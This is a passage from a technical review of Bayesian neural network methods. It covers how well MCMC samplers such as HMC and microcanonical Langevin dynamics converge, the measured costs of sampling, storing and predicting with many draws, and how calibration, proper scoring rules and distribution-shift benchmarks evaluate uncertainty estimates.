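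Hoffman did not claim that the chains had converged. He reasoned that if exchanged units were the only obstacle, R-hat would fail for the weights and pass for every prediction, but the results did not quite fit that pattern. He was not sure that anyone, including his own team, had obtained an unbiased sample from the posterior of such a network. He concluded that HMC for neural networks is much less hopeless than he had thought. Sommer and Rügamer point out that early studies could run only a few long chains, whereas more recent work on the same kinds of model runs many in parallel.

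The good performance on clean data was measured on the 720 draws, so it holds whether or not they represent the posterior. The dispute affects the ranking of less compute-intensive methods by closeness to HMC and the claim that the exact posterior does badly on corrupted images, because both depend on convergence.

### Chains that settled and then moved

In *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026) tested a theory of how networks of limited width learn. They sampled fully connected networks with up to about ten hidden layers and around a million weights, on training sets of up to about a thousand examples. Many of the chains ran for about ten million updates, which is direct evidence of how long sampling can take.

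In most of the experiments, independent chains agreed closely, including on the distribution of predictions for individual test points. The exception was classifying cars and planes in CIFAR-10 photographs with 2.5 training examples for each unit in a layer. The chains settled once in networks with up to five hidden layers, but with six or more, they stayed at one level of error for a long time before the error on both training and test data dropped sharply to a new level. Baglioni and colleagues never saw a chain return to the first level.

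The first level looked like equilibrium. Its averages were steady, continued the trend from shallower networks, and matched the theory's predictions, which the final level did not. Two Langevin samplers, one with an accept step and one without, stayed at the first level for up to millions of updates, as did a sampler that uses no gradients. The No-U-Turn Sampler, which moves much further in each iteration, left it after a few hundred iterations. All four samplers ended at the same final level, so an error in any one of them is an unlikely cause of the drop. The drop became more pronounced as the networks and datasets grew in proportion, so it is not limited to small networks.

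These results weaken the argument that the 2021 chains were warmed up for long enough. Izmailov and colleagues judged the warm-up sufficient because performance had levelled off after 50 iterations, and they then ran each chain for 240 more. A plateau of a few hundred iterations could have lasted longer than that, and if all the chains were still on it, their R-hat values would have been near 1. The comparison is loose, because the 2021 image network had a different design and far more data per weight. There is no evidence that its performance would move to a second level in a longer run. If it did, the predictions there could be better or worse than those from the 720 draws.

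Baglioni and colleagues still consider sampling at this scale useful, and they expect it to be feasible for networks with 10,000 units per layer and about as many training examples. Theoretical bounds on convergence time are uninformative above roughly 100 parameters, so the only way to find a plateau of this kind is to keep running the chains after they appear to have settled.

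## Measured costs of sampling, storing and predicting with many networks

Few users could repeat a reference run that takes 61 million passes over the data. Using sampled networks for everyday predictions requires computing the draws once, storing them for as long as the model is in use, and running every draw on each new input. Recent research has mostly reduced the computation needed to produce the draws. Sommer and Rügamer consider prediction the main practical obstacle that remains.

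### Starting chains from trained networks

Much of the recent saving comes from the Bayesian deep ensemble, which starts a Markov chain from each member of a deep ensemble. Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, describe a version that needs little tuning by hand:

1. Train several networks from different random starts.
2. Start a chain at each trained network, using the learning rate from training as the first step size.
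3. Run 40,000 warm-up steps, and adjust the step size so that the error in the energy stays near a target that becomes stricter over time.
4. Run another 10,000 steps to set how far the chain travels before it forgets its direction.
5. Run 10,000 sampling steps and keep every tenth setting, which leaves 1,000 draws per chain.
6. Average the predictions over the draws from all the chains.

A chain that starts at random weights usually begins where the posterior density is extremely low, and it can get stuck there or take a long time to leave. Ordinary training reaches a region of high density much faster. If each chain starts from its own trained network, it only has to explore the area around that network, and the chains can run in parallel.

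Warm-up is still necessary because typical draws lie far from a peak. In a Gaussian posterior with 11.2 million independent parameters of standard deviation 1, nearly all draws lie about 3,350 standard deviations from the peak. If the chains never move between regions, the method also gives settings such as A, B and C the same wrong weights as the plain ensemble.

The sampler in steps 3 to 5 is microcanonical Langevin Monte Carlo. Unlike the particle in HMC, the microcanonical particle keeps a constant speed, and the gradient only turns it. For a small time step Δt, the direction u (a vector of length 1) changes by

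change in u = Δt × (part of the gradient at right angles to u) / (d − 1)

where d is the number of parameters. The sampler rescales u to length 1, moves the particle and adds a small random turn. Suppose there are two parameters, the particle is moving in the direction (1, 0), the gradient is (3, 4) and Δt is 0.1. The 3 has no effect, because it points along the path. The 4 changes the direction to (1, 0.4), which becomes (0.93, 0.37) after rescaling.

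With exact motion, these dynamics leave the posterior unchanged however large the random turns are. The method has no accept step and uses the energy to control the error from finite steps. It computes two gradients per step, so every chain takes 120,000 gradients and parallel chains finish together. The No-U-Turn Sampler takes up to 1,024 gradients per draw by default. If it nearly always reaches that limit, 1,100 draws take about 1.1 million gradients, nine times as many.

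### Sampling time compared with training time

Sommer and colleagues timed both samplers on six small regression datasets, using a network with two hidden layers of 16 units. The table gives the times in minutes.

| Dataset | Training the ensemble | Added by No-U-Turn sampling | Added by microcanonical sampling | Microcanonical sampling ÷ training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 0.62 | 2.25 | 0.84 | 1.4 |
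| Bike sharing | 5.67 | 48.29 | 5.40 | 1.0 |
| Concrete | 0.33 | 1.56 | 0.77 | 2.3 |
| Energy | 0.39 | 1.11 | 0.75 | 1.9 |
| Protein | 12.37 | 152.85 | 19.50 | 1.6 |
| Yacht | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 4.0 |

Sommer and Rügamer cite results like these to argue that sampling now takes about as long as training once each chain has a good starting point. With older methods and software, sampling took 10 or 100 times as long as training.

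In March 2026, Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues reported in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* that a Bayesian deep ensemble took 12.2 times as long per member as a plain deep ensemble on the airfoil data and 8.3 times as long on ionosphere, a classification dataset with 351 rows.

Both findings can be true because the chain has a fixed length, while training stops when the error on held-out data stops improving, which can happen early on a small dataset. If training stops after the equivalent of 10,000 full-data gradients, a chain of 120,000 gradients takes 12 times as long. If training needs 120,000, the two take equally long.

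This does not fully explain the airfoil data, on which training and sampling together took 2.4 times as long as training alone in the 2025 timings and 12.2 times as long in 2026. The 2026 network had four hidden layers instead of two, and the experiments involved thousands of members. Start-up time, such as compiling the code, may account for some of the gap. Suppose start-up takes 30 seconds once per phase, and each batch of networks then takes 5 seconds to train and 60 to sample. For one batch, training takes 35 seconds and sampling takes 90, a ratio of 2.6. For hundreds of batches, start-up adds little to either total and the ratio approaches 12.

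Sampling was still worth the time in these tests. On airfoil, Kobialka and colleagues compared 10 chains with 125 plain networks, which took about as long to produce. The log predictive density was 0.77 for the chains and 0.03 for the plain ensemble, so the chains gave the observed outcomes about twice the probability density on a typical test case. On ionosphere, a single chain scored −0.15, while 8,000 plain networks scored −0.29 and took nearly 1,000 times as much computation. A plain ensemble leaves out the spread around each trained network, and adding members does not supply it. The accuracies on ionosphere, 94.4% and 91.5%, differ by only about two test cases, because the test set has about 70 rows.

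The comparison matched the time taken to produce the networks but not the time taken to predict with them. Ten chains of 1,000 draws require 10,000 network passes for every prediction, while the plain ensemble requires 125.

Sommer and Rügamer co-wrote all these timing studies and helped to develop the method. The ratio of 12.2 is more credible because it counts against their argument. Parity with training time also depends on the chain length they chose, and it does not show that chains of that length reach the posterior. Baglioni and colleagues saw chains settle for up to millions of updates before moving on.

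### Sampling larger networks with minibatches

A chain that needs 120,000 gradients over the full data is impractical for large datasets. In *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) estimate the gradient from minibatches and use its noise in place of the random turns. They prove that, in the limit of small steps, this leaves the posterior unchanged if the noise is equally strong in every direction. The noise in a network is unequal, so they divide each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its noise. On a ten-parameter Gaussian with unequal noise, this rescaling reduced the squared bias from 0.245 to 0.038, which is still far above the full-data sampler's 0.0001.

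The chains also diverged in larger networks until the researchers added a safeguard. The sampler tracks the energy error, goes back one step whenever the error is in the largest 2% of expected errors, and adjusts the step size. This takes much less computation than an accept step but does not make the draws exact.

Minibatches did not reduce the number of passes over the data needed for a good result. On the energy dataset, the full-data sampler had a log predictive density of 2.20, while the minibatch sampler had 1.67 with the same number of steps and 2.02 with the same number of passes. On the airfoil dataset, the corresponding figures were 0.67, 0.44 and 0.63. This fits the theorem of Pillai and colleagues that minibatch sampling needs about as much data processing as full-data sampling. Minibatches do let a chain move many times in one pass, which makes short runs on large datasets possible.

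Sommer and Rügamer collect four results to show that sampling works at larger sizes.

| Network and task | Sampled parameters | Measure | Without sampling | With sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 images | 11.2 million | Log predictive density (higher is better) | −0.30 | −0.26 |
| | | Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Vision transformer, Imagenette images | 22 million | Log predictive density (higher is better) | −0.99 | −0.77 |
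| | | Accuracy | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Wide convolutional network, CIFAR-10 images | 73 million | Log loss (lower is better) | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| | | Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| Llama 3, a language model | 218 million of 8 billion | Detection of unfamiliar text | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| | | Loss on English (lower is better) | 4.20 | 4.40 |

The table supports the claim that sampling is feasible and often improves predicted probabilities, but it has no running times. The baselines also differ, and a single network is easier to beat than an ensemble. The table compares sampling with a deep ensemble for the two smaller networks, with a single network whose weights are averaged along the training path for the 73-million-parameter network, and with ordinary gradient descent for Llama 3.

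The choice of sampler mattered little on ResNet-18. In the full results of Sommer and colleagues, their sampler scored −0.260 and cyclical SGLD, an older method, scored −0.258. On the vision transformer, their sampler was slightly ahead, at −0.771 against −0.782. The results for the two largest models come from Paulin and colleagues and Duffield and colleagues, who were also testing their own samplers or software.

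The Llama 3 result is a trade-off between detecting unfamiliar text and predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). A detection score of 0.95 means that the model assigns more uncertainty to an unfamiliar text than to a familiar one in 95% of pairs. If the loss is the usual log loss per token, a rise of 0.20 means that the model typically gives the correct next token 18% less probability. This trade-off may suit a system that must pass unfamiliar requests to a person, but not one that mainly writes English. Sommer and Rügamer consider the benefit for open-ended writing unclear and see more promise in using language models for classification, such as sorting medical cases by urgency.

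In some measurements on mid-sized networks, sampling took no longer than training. Kobialka and colleagues trained ten image classifiers of 76,106 parameters in 11.6 minutes, and sampling raised the total to 14.4 minutes, about 25% more. Mean-field variational inference took 15.8 minutes and predicted worse. *Guiding Posterior Exploration with Optimizer-Derived Geometry* (Schlager, Sommer and colleagues, 2026) reports 1 to 1.5 hours to train four starting networks of 60,000 parameters and at most another hour to sample.

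Warm-up can take a large part of the sampling time, as in the 2025 method, where it accounts for 50,000 of the 60,000 steps. Schlager and colleagues shorten it by reusing statistics that common training algorithms already keep, such as a running average of each weight's squared gradient. These statistics indicate how steep the posterior is in different directions, which the sampler would otherwise have to estimate during warm-up. Averaged over five tasks, chains that used them and skipped warm-up improved the uncertainty scores by 9–10% over a plain ensemble, compared with 4% for a sampler that estimated its scales during warm-up.

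The timing of a single run leaves out tuning. The scores in that study are for the best of three step sizes on each dataset, so a user who repeats the search has to run the sampler three times. All the experiments took about 1,750 hours in total on graphics processors. The minibatch microcanonical sampler may reduce tuning time. On a language model with 10.8 million parameters, it improved on the starting network at every initial step size over four orders of magnitude, whereas a standard sampler failed badly when the step size was wrong.

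### Storing the draws

Each draw is a full copy of the sampled weights. At four bytes per weight, 1,000 draws take 45 GB for ResNet-18, 88 GB for the 22-million-parameter vision transformer, 292 GB for the 73-million-parameter network and 872 GB for the sampled part of Llama 3. Storing 1,000 draws of all 8 billion Llama 3 weights would take 32 TB. Small networks can also need a lot of storage if there are many chains. Kobialka and colleagues ran up to 10,000 chains with 1,000 draws each, and the compressed draws from a single experiment took about 100 GB.

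Sommer and Rügamer regard disk space as cheap and recommend keeping most or all of the draws, except for extremely large networks. A program can write the draws to disk while the processor continues sampling. Memory is a harder problem during prediction. If 88 GB of weights do not fit in the processor's memory, the system has to load them in portions for every batch of inputs, which can take longer than the calculation.

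### Running every draw on each new input

A prediction takes one pass through the network for each draw. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that recent sampled networks can take up to 1,000 times as long per prediction as a single network, even with the passes divided among ten processor cores. Suppose an engineer wants failure probabilities for 10,000 machines every night, and a single network takes 10 milliseconds per machine. The single network would finish in 100 seconds. A sampled network that took 1,000 times as long would need about 28 hours, so it would still be running when the next night's job was due to start.

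The number of draws needed depends on what the user wants to know. Klein and colleagues found that the average entropy of the individual predictions, the usual measure of aleatoric uncertainty, was stable with few draws, but that mutual information needed many more, especially on unfamiliar images. Mutual information measures disagreement among the draws, so it is always zero for a single draw, and it is too low on average for a small set. A system that relies on disagreement to detect unfamiliar inputs therefore needs more draws than one that only classifies familiar ones.

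### Predicting with fewer passes

Thinning keeps only every tenth or hundredth draw, which loses little when neighbouring draws are nearly identical. In the earlier chain with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours, 1,000 draws are equivalent to about 53 independent ones. Keeping every tenth leaves 100 draws, equivalent to about 48 independent ones, so storage and prediction time fall by 90% while the number of effective draws falls by 9%. Keeping every hundredth leaves only 10 draws, which could easily miss setting C in the inspection example. Sommer and Rügamer object that thinning ignores how useful each draw is, and that estimating a rare event may require more or different draws than estimating an average.

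Distillation compresses the draws after sampling into a smaller set or a cheaper model that gives similar predictions. In the inspection example, 1,000 draws contain about 600 copies of A, 300 of B and 100 of C. Keeping one copy of each, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, loses nothing and takes three passes instead of 1,000. No two draws of a neural network are identical, so a distillation method needs a rule for which differences to keep. If it preserves only the averaged probabilities, it loses the disagreement among draws that distinguishes a fair coin from one that always lands on the same unknown side. It may also fail on inputs unlike those used for the compression. Sommer and Rügamer present distillation as the next research priority, not as a finished tool.

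Another option is to run the draws in random order and stop once the decision is clear. By the earlier rule of thumb, (2σ / gap)², it takes about 5 draws to show that a machine with an average failure probability of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.112 is above the threshold of 0.05. For the machine with an average of 0.067, it takes about 170. If 95% of machines are like the first and 5% like the second, this method takes about 13 passes per machine on average instead of 1,000.

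Early stopping can fail when a rare setting determines the decision. If the first ten draws miss C, the threshold appears more than four standard errors away, so the engineer stops and wrongly leaves the machine alone. Requiring a minimum number of draws reduces this risk but also reduces the computation saved. Checking after every draw also makes a false result by chance more likely. Sommer and Rügamer point to a 2026 proposal for stopping rules based on e-values, a measure of evidence that remains valid no matter when the user stops.

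Single-pass approximations use no random draws. The probabilistic forward pass, which Klein and colleagues use, gives every weight and every unit's output a mean and a variance, and calculates those of each layer's outputs from those of its weights and inputs. Suppose a weight has mean 2 and variance 0.25, and its input has mean 1 and variance 0.04. If the two are independent, their product has mean 2 × 1 = 2 and variance 0.25 × (1² + 0.04) + 2² × 0.04 = 0.42. A unit adds up such products, and the method treats the sum as Gaussian.

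On small embedded processors, this method was up to 3,900 times faster than variational prediction with repeated draws when processing only a few inputs at a time. Part of that gain comes from code that the researchers tuned for the processor. The method detected unfamiliar images about as well as the variational network it replaced. However, it requires weights that follow independent Gaussians, so it cannot use the draws from a Bayesian deep ensemble. The baseline was also a variational approximation, and Izmailov and colleagues found that this family was the furthest from HMC among the weight-averaging methods they tested. Summarising the outputs by a mean and a variance also makes it harder to tell ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones.

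Sampling only part of a network reduces the computing time for sampling and prediction and the storage needed, but the saving in prediction depends on where that part is. The sampled weights of Llama 3 are 2.7% of the total. If they are all in the last layers, the system can run the other 97.3% once per input and repeat only the last layers for each draw. With 1,000 draws, if computing time is proportional to the number of weights, a prediction then takes about 28 times as long as a single pass (0.973 + 0.027 × 1,000) instead of 1,000 times as long.

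Low-rank adapters are small matrices that developers add to a trained model and adjust while the original weights stay fixed. A rank-16 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, so storing 1,000 draws takes 0.5 GB instead of 67 GB. But developers often place adapters in every layer, and a change in the first layer alters the input to all the later ones. Nearly the whole pass must then be repeated for each draw, so these adapters save storage but little prediction time.

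Fixing most of the weights also removes their uncertainty from the prediction. If the fixed layers would contribute a variance of 1.0 and the sampled layers contribute 0.2, the system reports 0.2 and appears much too certain. Klein and colleagues note that treating too few weights as uncertain can also make predictions worse, and that nobody has established how many are enough.

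## Tests on held-out and shifted data

The simplest way to check a model's predictions, whatever method produced them, is to compare them with labelled cases the model did not see in training. This requires no simulated data or long reference run, but it does require a way to score a predicted probability against an event that either happened or did not.

### Calibration and its measurement

A model is calibrated if the events to which it gives a probability of 0.8 happen 80% of the time. A single case cannot show this, so researchers group cases with similar probabilities. For a classifier, they usually sort the test cases into bins by confidence, which is the probability of the class the model considers most likely. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

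calibration error = Σ (cases in the bin / all cases) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 images.

| Confidence | Images | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.012 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.018 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 500 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.030 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.845 | 0.809 | | 0.060 |

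The classifier is underconfident on the hardest images and overconfident on the rest. With one bin for all 1,000 images, these errors partly cancel and the calibration error drops to 0.036, although no prediction has changed. With many narrow bins, chance alone adds to the measured error. If a bin holds 50 images with a confidence of 0.8, the accuracy of a perfectly calibrated model still differs from 0.8 by about 0.045 on average.

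A model can also be calibrated but useless. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, point out that predicting the overall frequency of the event for every case makes the predictions perfectly calibrated but uninformative. The fleet model that ignores load does this, giving every machine a failure probability of 0.055 when 5.5% of the machines fail.

### The log score and the Brier score

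Proper scoring rules avoid this problem because a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. The log loss of a forecast is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual outcome, so it is the negative log predictive density. The Brier score of a yes-or-no forecast p is (p − 1)² if the event happens and p² if it does not. Lower is better for both. The table compares three forecasts for the fleet, in which the heavily loaded half fails with probability 0.10 and the lightly loaded half with probability 0.01.

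| Forecast for heavy and light load | Calibration error | Brier score | Log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.055 and 0.055 | 0 | 0.0520 | 0.307 |
| 0.10 and 0.01 | 0 | 0.0500 | 0.275 |
| 0.15 and 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.0512 | 0.283 |

The third forecast has the worst calibration error, but it beats the base rate on both proper scores because it separates the two halves of the fleet, even though it overstates the risk of one.

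The Brier score splits into three terms that show where the difference comes from:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Uncertainty is the Brier score from always forecasting the base rate, here 0.055 × 0.945 = 0.0520. Resolution measures how far the outcome rates in different groups differ from the base rate, and knowing the load lowers the score by 0.0020. Reliability is the squared calibration error averaged over the cases, and the exaggeration in the forecasts raises the score by 0.0012.

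Log loss and the Brier score treat extreme probabilities differently. If a failure has a true probability of 0.001 and the model gives 0.00001, the expected log loss rises by 46% and the expected Brier score by only 0.1%. The Brier score is therefore poor at detecting errors in the probabilities of rare disasters, while a few confident mistakes can dominate the log loss.

For numerical predictions, researchers usually measure coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals, and sharpness, the width of those intervals. Wager, Moustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Modelling magnetic material properties with uncertainty-aware neural networks*, also check how well the uncertainties rank the test cases. They remove the cases one at a time, starting with the most uncertain, and see whether the average error of the rest falls. On a dataset of magnetic transition temperatures,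 these checks revealed differences between models that were not visible from accuracy alone.

### What held-out labels cannot test

Scoring predictions one held-out label at a time tests the averaged prediction but not the posterior that produced it. In the inspection example, the failure probabilities under settings A, B and C average to 0.067. A second engineer who is certain of a single setting with a failure probability of 0.067 would get the same log loss and Brier score on every machine, although the first engineer has 0.087 bits of epistemic uncertainty and the second has none. Only a test that scores joint predictions for several machines could distinguish the two engineers.

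Even an exact posterior can fail a held-out test. If 10,000 new machines all share the same setting, about 2%, 5% or 40% of them fail, depending on the setting, so the forecast of 0.067 looks miscalibrated in each case. Bayesian calibration holds on average over settings drawn from the prior, as in simulation-based calibration, but real data come from only one setting. Heiss and colleagues add that a wrong prior removes even this average guarantee.

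A good held-out score is evidence that a model predicts individual cases well when they resemble the held-out data, but only weak evidence that its posterior is correct.

### A wrong model and a narrow posterior

As in the fleet example, more data narrow a wrong model's posterior around the best answer that model can give, which is still wrong, and a calibration error of zero does not rule this out. Wrongly assuming independence does similar harm by making the posterior narrow too fast.

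Suppose a dataset's 1,000 rows are 100 cases copied ten times each. The outcome has a known standard deviation of 1, the prior is flat, and the model treats the rows as independent. With 100 real cases, the standard error of the estimated average is 1/√100 = 0.1. The model's standard error is based on 1,000 cases, which gives 1/√1,000 ≈ 0.032, so its interval is √10 ≈ 3.2 times too narrow. Its nominal 95% interval contains the true average only about 46% of the time.

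Predictions for new cases also include the randomness of the outcomes, which is modeled correctly. The stated variance for the average of m new cases is 1/m + 1/1,000, but the correct variance is 1/m + 1/100.

| Number of new cases averaged | Real coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 94% |
| 100 | 85% |
| 1,000 | 60% |
| Unlimited | 46% |

A held-out test that scores each case separately would barely reveal this error, but the error matters to someone who acts on totals, such as a manager who budgets for next year's failures across a large fleet.

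Copies can also spoil the test. A random split puts copies of most cases in both the training and test data, so the test includes cases the model has already seen. Real data often contain a milder form of this problem, such as many measurements from one patient. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026) split their cells at random, so cells from one donor could appear in both sets. They found that accuracy did not vary by donor or laboratory.

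### The 2019 benchmark

Held-out data from the same source as the training data are an easy test. Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of uncertainty methods, including ensembles of ten models, under distribution shift. They trained classifiers on the CIFAR-10 photographs and on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and tested them on 80 distorted versions of each test set (16 kinds of distortion at five intensities). They also trained a model on 37 million records of online advertisements to predict clicks, and simulated shift by replacing some of the input values with random ones.

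The table gives the median over the shifted versions. The Brier scores sum the squared errors over all classes, so for a yes-or-no outcome they are twice as large as scores computed from one class alone.

| Method | Calibration error, CIFAR-10 | Brier, CIFAR-10 | Calibration error, ImageNet | Brier, ImageNet | Brier, ad clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.425 | 0.102 | 0.733 | 0.385 |
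| Single network, temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.392 | 0.072 | 0.726 | 0.391 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.299 | 0.032 | 0.667 | 0.366 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.349 | 0.043 | 0.754 | 0.373 |
| Dropout, last layer only | 0.136 | 0.416 | 0.071 | 0.723 | 0.379 |
| Mean-field variational | 0.064 | 0.363 | – | – | 0.512 |
| Mean-field variational, last layer only | 0.135 | 0.431 | 0.106 | 0.766 | 0.396 |

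The ensemble had the best Brier score in all three tests. Its size did not explain the result, since a single network with twice as many filters was no better calibrated. Five members gave most of the gain. Calibration error alone is not enough to compare the methods, because on ImageNet dropout had less than half the calibration error of the single network but a worse Brier score.

The results for advertisements are poor in absolute terms. About 25% of the records are clicks, so always predicting 25% would score about 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375, no matter how scrambled the inputs were. The single network did worse. Only the ensemble and full dropout did better, and dropout did so only slightly.

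Mean-field variational inference did best on shifted images of handwritten digits but worst on the advertisements, so the ranking on a small problem did not hold on a large one. In later work, long HMC runs did worse than an ensemble on corrupted photographs, which supports the view that a method's score on this kind of test does not measure how close it is to the posterior.

### Rankings from 2025 and 2026

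Artificial distortions may not resemble the changes in data that occur when a model is in use. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models for eight tasks with natural shifts, such as a new mammography scanner, a different staining protocol for tissue samples or photographs from other places. Ensembles improved calibration on both familiar and shifted data, whatever other correction the researchers applied. Classifiers built on large pre-trained networks were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch. Many of the gains under shift came with worse calibration on familiar data. The study did not compare Bayesian neural networks with each other.

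Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, tested whether such comparisons would give the same result with a different training sample. They compared six methods on five regression datasets. For each training size, they drew 50 random subsets, trained every method on each subset and scored the trained models on a fixed test set. Their main score, the continuous ranked probability score, extends the Brier score to numerical outcomes by comparing the whole predicted distribution with the observed value. The table gives the posterior probability that Monte Carlo dropout has a better average score than a deep ensemble.

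| Training rows | Synthetic | Energy | Concrete | Kin8nm | Yacht |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1% | 98% | 91% | 99% | 13% |
| 50 | over 99% | over 99% | 84% | over 99% | 1% |
| 100 | over 99% | 94% | 83% | over 99% | under 1% |
| 200 | over 99% | 2% | 45% | over 99% | – |
| 500 | over 99% | – | 95% | over 99% | – |

Which method is better depends on the dataset, and on two of the five datasets the ranking clearly reverses as the training set grows. On the synthetic data with 50 rows, dropout is almost certainly better on average, but a new experiment would still rank the two methods correctly only 72% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes at least 200 rows.

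The probabilities in the table are probably too extreme, for the same reason as in the example of copied rows. The concrete dataset has 721 rows available for training, so two random subsets of 500 share about 69% of their rows, and results vary less than they would across 50 fresh datasets. The networks were also small, with two hidden layers of 64 units, so the study does not show how stable the rankings are for large ones.

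Data shift can also change how calibration methods rank. *MVC-Bench* (2026), a test of medical models that combine images and text, ranked the methods on familiar data and again on data from elsewhere. It compared the rankings using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Across 30 comparisons, the average correlation was −0.06, 17 were negative, and none showed significant agreement. A user who chooses a calibration method on familiar data may therefore have little reason to expect it to be the best elsewhere. The outside datasets differed in equipment, patients and frequency of disease at the same time, so the result does not identify which change was responsible.

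### Inputs unlike the training data

A harder test gives the model inputs unlike its training data. In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) built two datasets of points in a plane, so they knew the true probability of each class at every point. They compared four neural network methods, including an ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout, with two non-parametric Bayesian models, whose complexity can grow with the data. Most of the data lay within about 30 units of the centre in one dataset and 20 in the other. The unfamiliar test points lay 80 to 120 or 700 to 1,000 units away.

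All six methods were fairly well calibrated on familiar data. On the unfamiliar points, most of the networks with ReLU units gave probabilities close to 1 and an uncertainty close to 0. Of the two non-parametric models, the Gaussian process gave about 0.5 with high uncertainty. The other started near 0.5 but moved towards 1 as the training set grew, which the researchers suspect is a numerical fault. Replacing the ReLU units with bounded ones helped the networks only sometimes.

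A calibration test can still favour a model whose confidence is unjustified. At the outer edge of one dataset, the true probabilities were extreme, and the networks matched them almost perfectly. The Gaussian process's predictions stayed closer to 0.5 and were less well calibrated there. Nothing in the training data supported the networks' predictions in that region, so they were right by luck, but a score computed from labels cannot show this. There are also so few outer points that they have little effect on an average over the whole test set.

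Saran and colleagues tested a mean-field variational network, Monte Carlo dropout and ten-member ensembles on real biological data. They trained each to predict which of three human proteins binds to a short stretch of RNA, and repeated every experiment with five random seeds. They then applied the models to eight coronavirus genomes. They measured uncertainty as the standard deviation of the predicted probability across draws or ensemble members.

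| Method | Median uncertainty, human | Median uncertainty, viral | Viral sequences flagged | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field variational | 0.0004 | 0.17 | 35% | 0.87 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.002 | 0.15 | 26% | 0.84 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.00001 | 0.12 | 41% | 0.89 |

The detection score is the share of pairs of human and viral sequences in which the viral sequence has the higher uncertainty. A sequence is flagged if its uncertainty is above the level that 95% of human sequences stay below. Even with detection scores near 0.9, this threshold misses 59% to 74% of the viral sequences. Because the viral genomes have no labels, the test shows how well the models detect unusual inputs, not whether their predictions for those inputs are wrong. Some of what the models learned from human RNA may also hold for viruses.

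Other experiments in the study exposed faults that the detection scores do not:

- When the training data became unbalanced, the ensemble grew more confident about all three proteins, including the one that had become relatively rare. The other two methods grew less certain about that protein.
- On a task of recognising cell types, dropout was uncertain about nearly every cell, with a typical standard deviation of 0.14 to 0.22, although it was right at least 98% of the time.
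- When the researchers swapped half of the labels of two classes, the draws disagreed much more about those classes. A correct posterior would have expressed this noise as an even split in the average prediction, not as disagreement.

Saran and colleagues prefer the variational network because its uncertainty moved in the expected direction on both kinds of data. The network was also the hardest to train. On one task, one run reached an accuracy of 0.65, while the other four reached 0.92 to 0.95.

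Better-structured variational methods may narrow the gap with ensembles. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, write each weight matrix as the product of two thin random matrices. This correlates the weights and requires up to 33 times fewer parameters than an ensemble of five. Their networks detected unfamiliar inputs much better than mean-field networks did, but the ensemble could still have a better log loss on familiar data. Gillis and Trappenberg rate deep ensembles as the standard to match, but say that some methods that measure an input's distance from the training data in a single pass detect unfamiliar inputs about as well.

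### Language models with Bayesian adapters

*Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) treats the weights of a low-rank adapter as uncertain while the rest of the language model stays fixed. The researchers trained the adapter on one set of multiple-choice science questions and tested it on other sets that were progressively less similar to the first.

| Test questions | Accuracy, ordinary adapter | Accuracy, Bayesian adapter | Calibration error, Bayesian | Log loss, Bayesian |
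|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 77.7% | 81.6% | 5.7% | 0.49 |
| Science, harder | 67.9% | 69.5% | 8.1% | 0.82 |
| Science, easier | 77.7% | 78.9% | 5.2% | 0.80 |
| Computer science | 42.0% | 46.3% | 11.1% | 1.22 |
| Engineering | 41.2% | 37.5% | 20.4% | 1.26 |
| Law | 37.4% | 37.9% | 16.5% | 1.42 |
| Health | 48.3% | 50.6% | 12.9% | 1.20 |

The Bayesian adapter was more accurate on six of the seven sets, but its probabilities were worse on subjects further from the training task. On engineering, it was right 37.5% of the time, and its average confidence was about 58% if the calibration error is all overconfidence. If the law questions have four options each, its log loss on them was worse than the 1.39 it would have had by giving each option 25%.

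### Temperature scaling

The most common repair for miscalibration is temperature scaling. A trained classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores to probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by a constant T before this conversion, with T chosen to minimize log loss on held-out data. This T is unrelated to the temperature of a cold posterior. A T above 1 moves the probabilities closer together. With two classes and T = 1.5, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.88.

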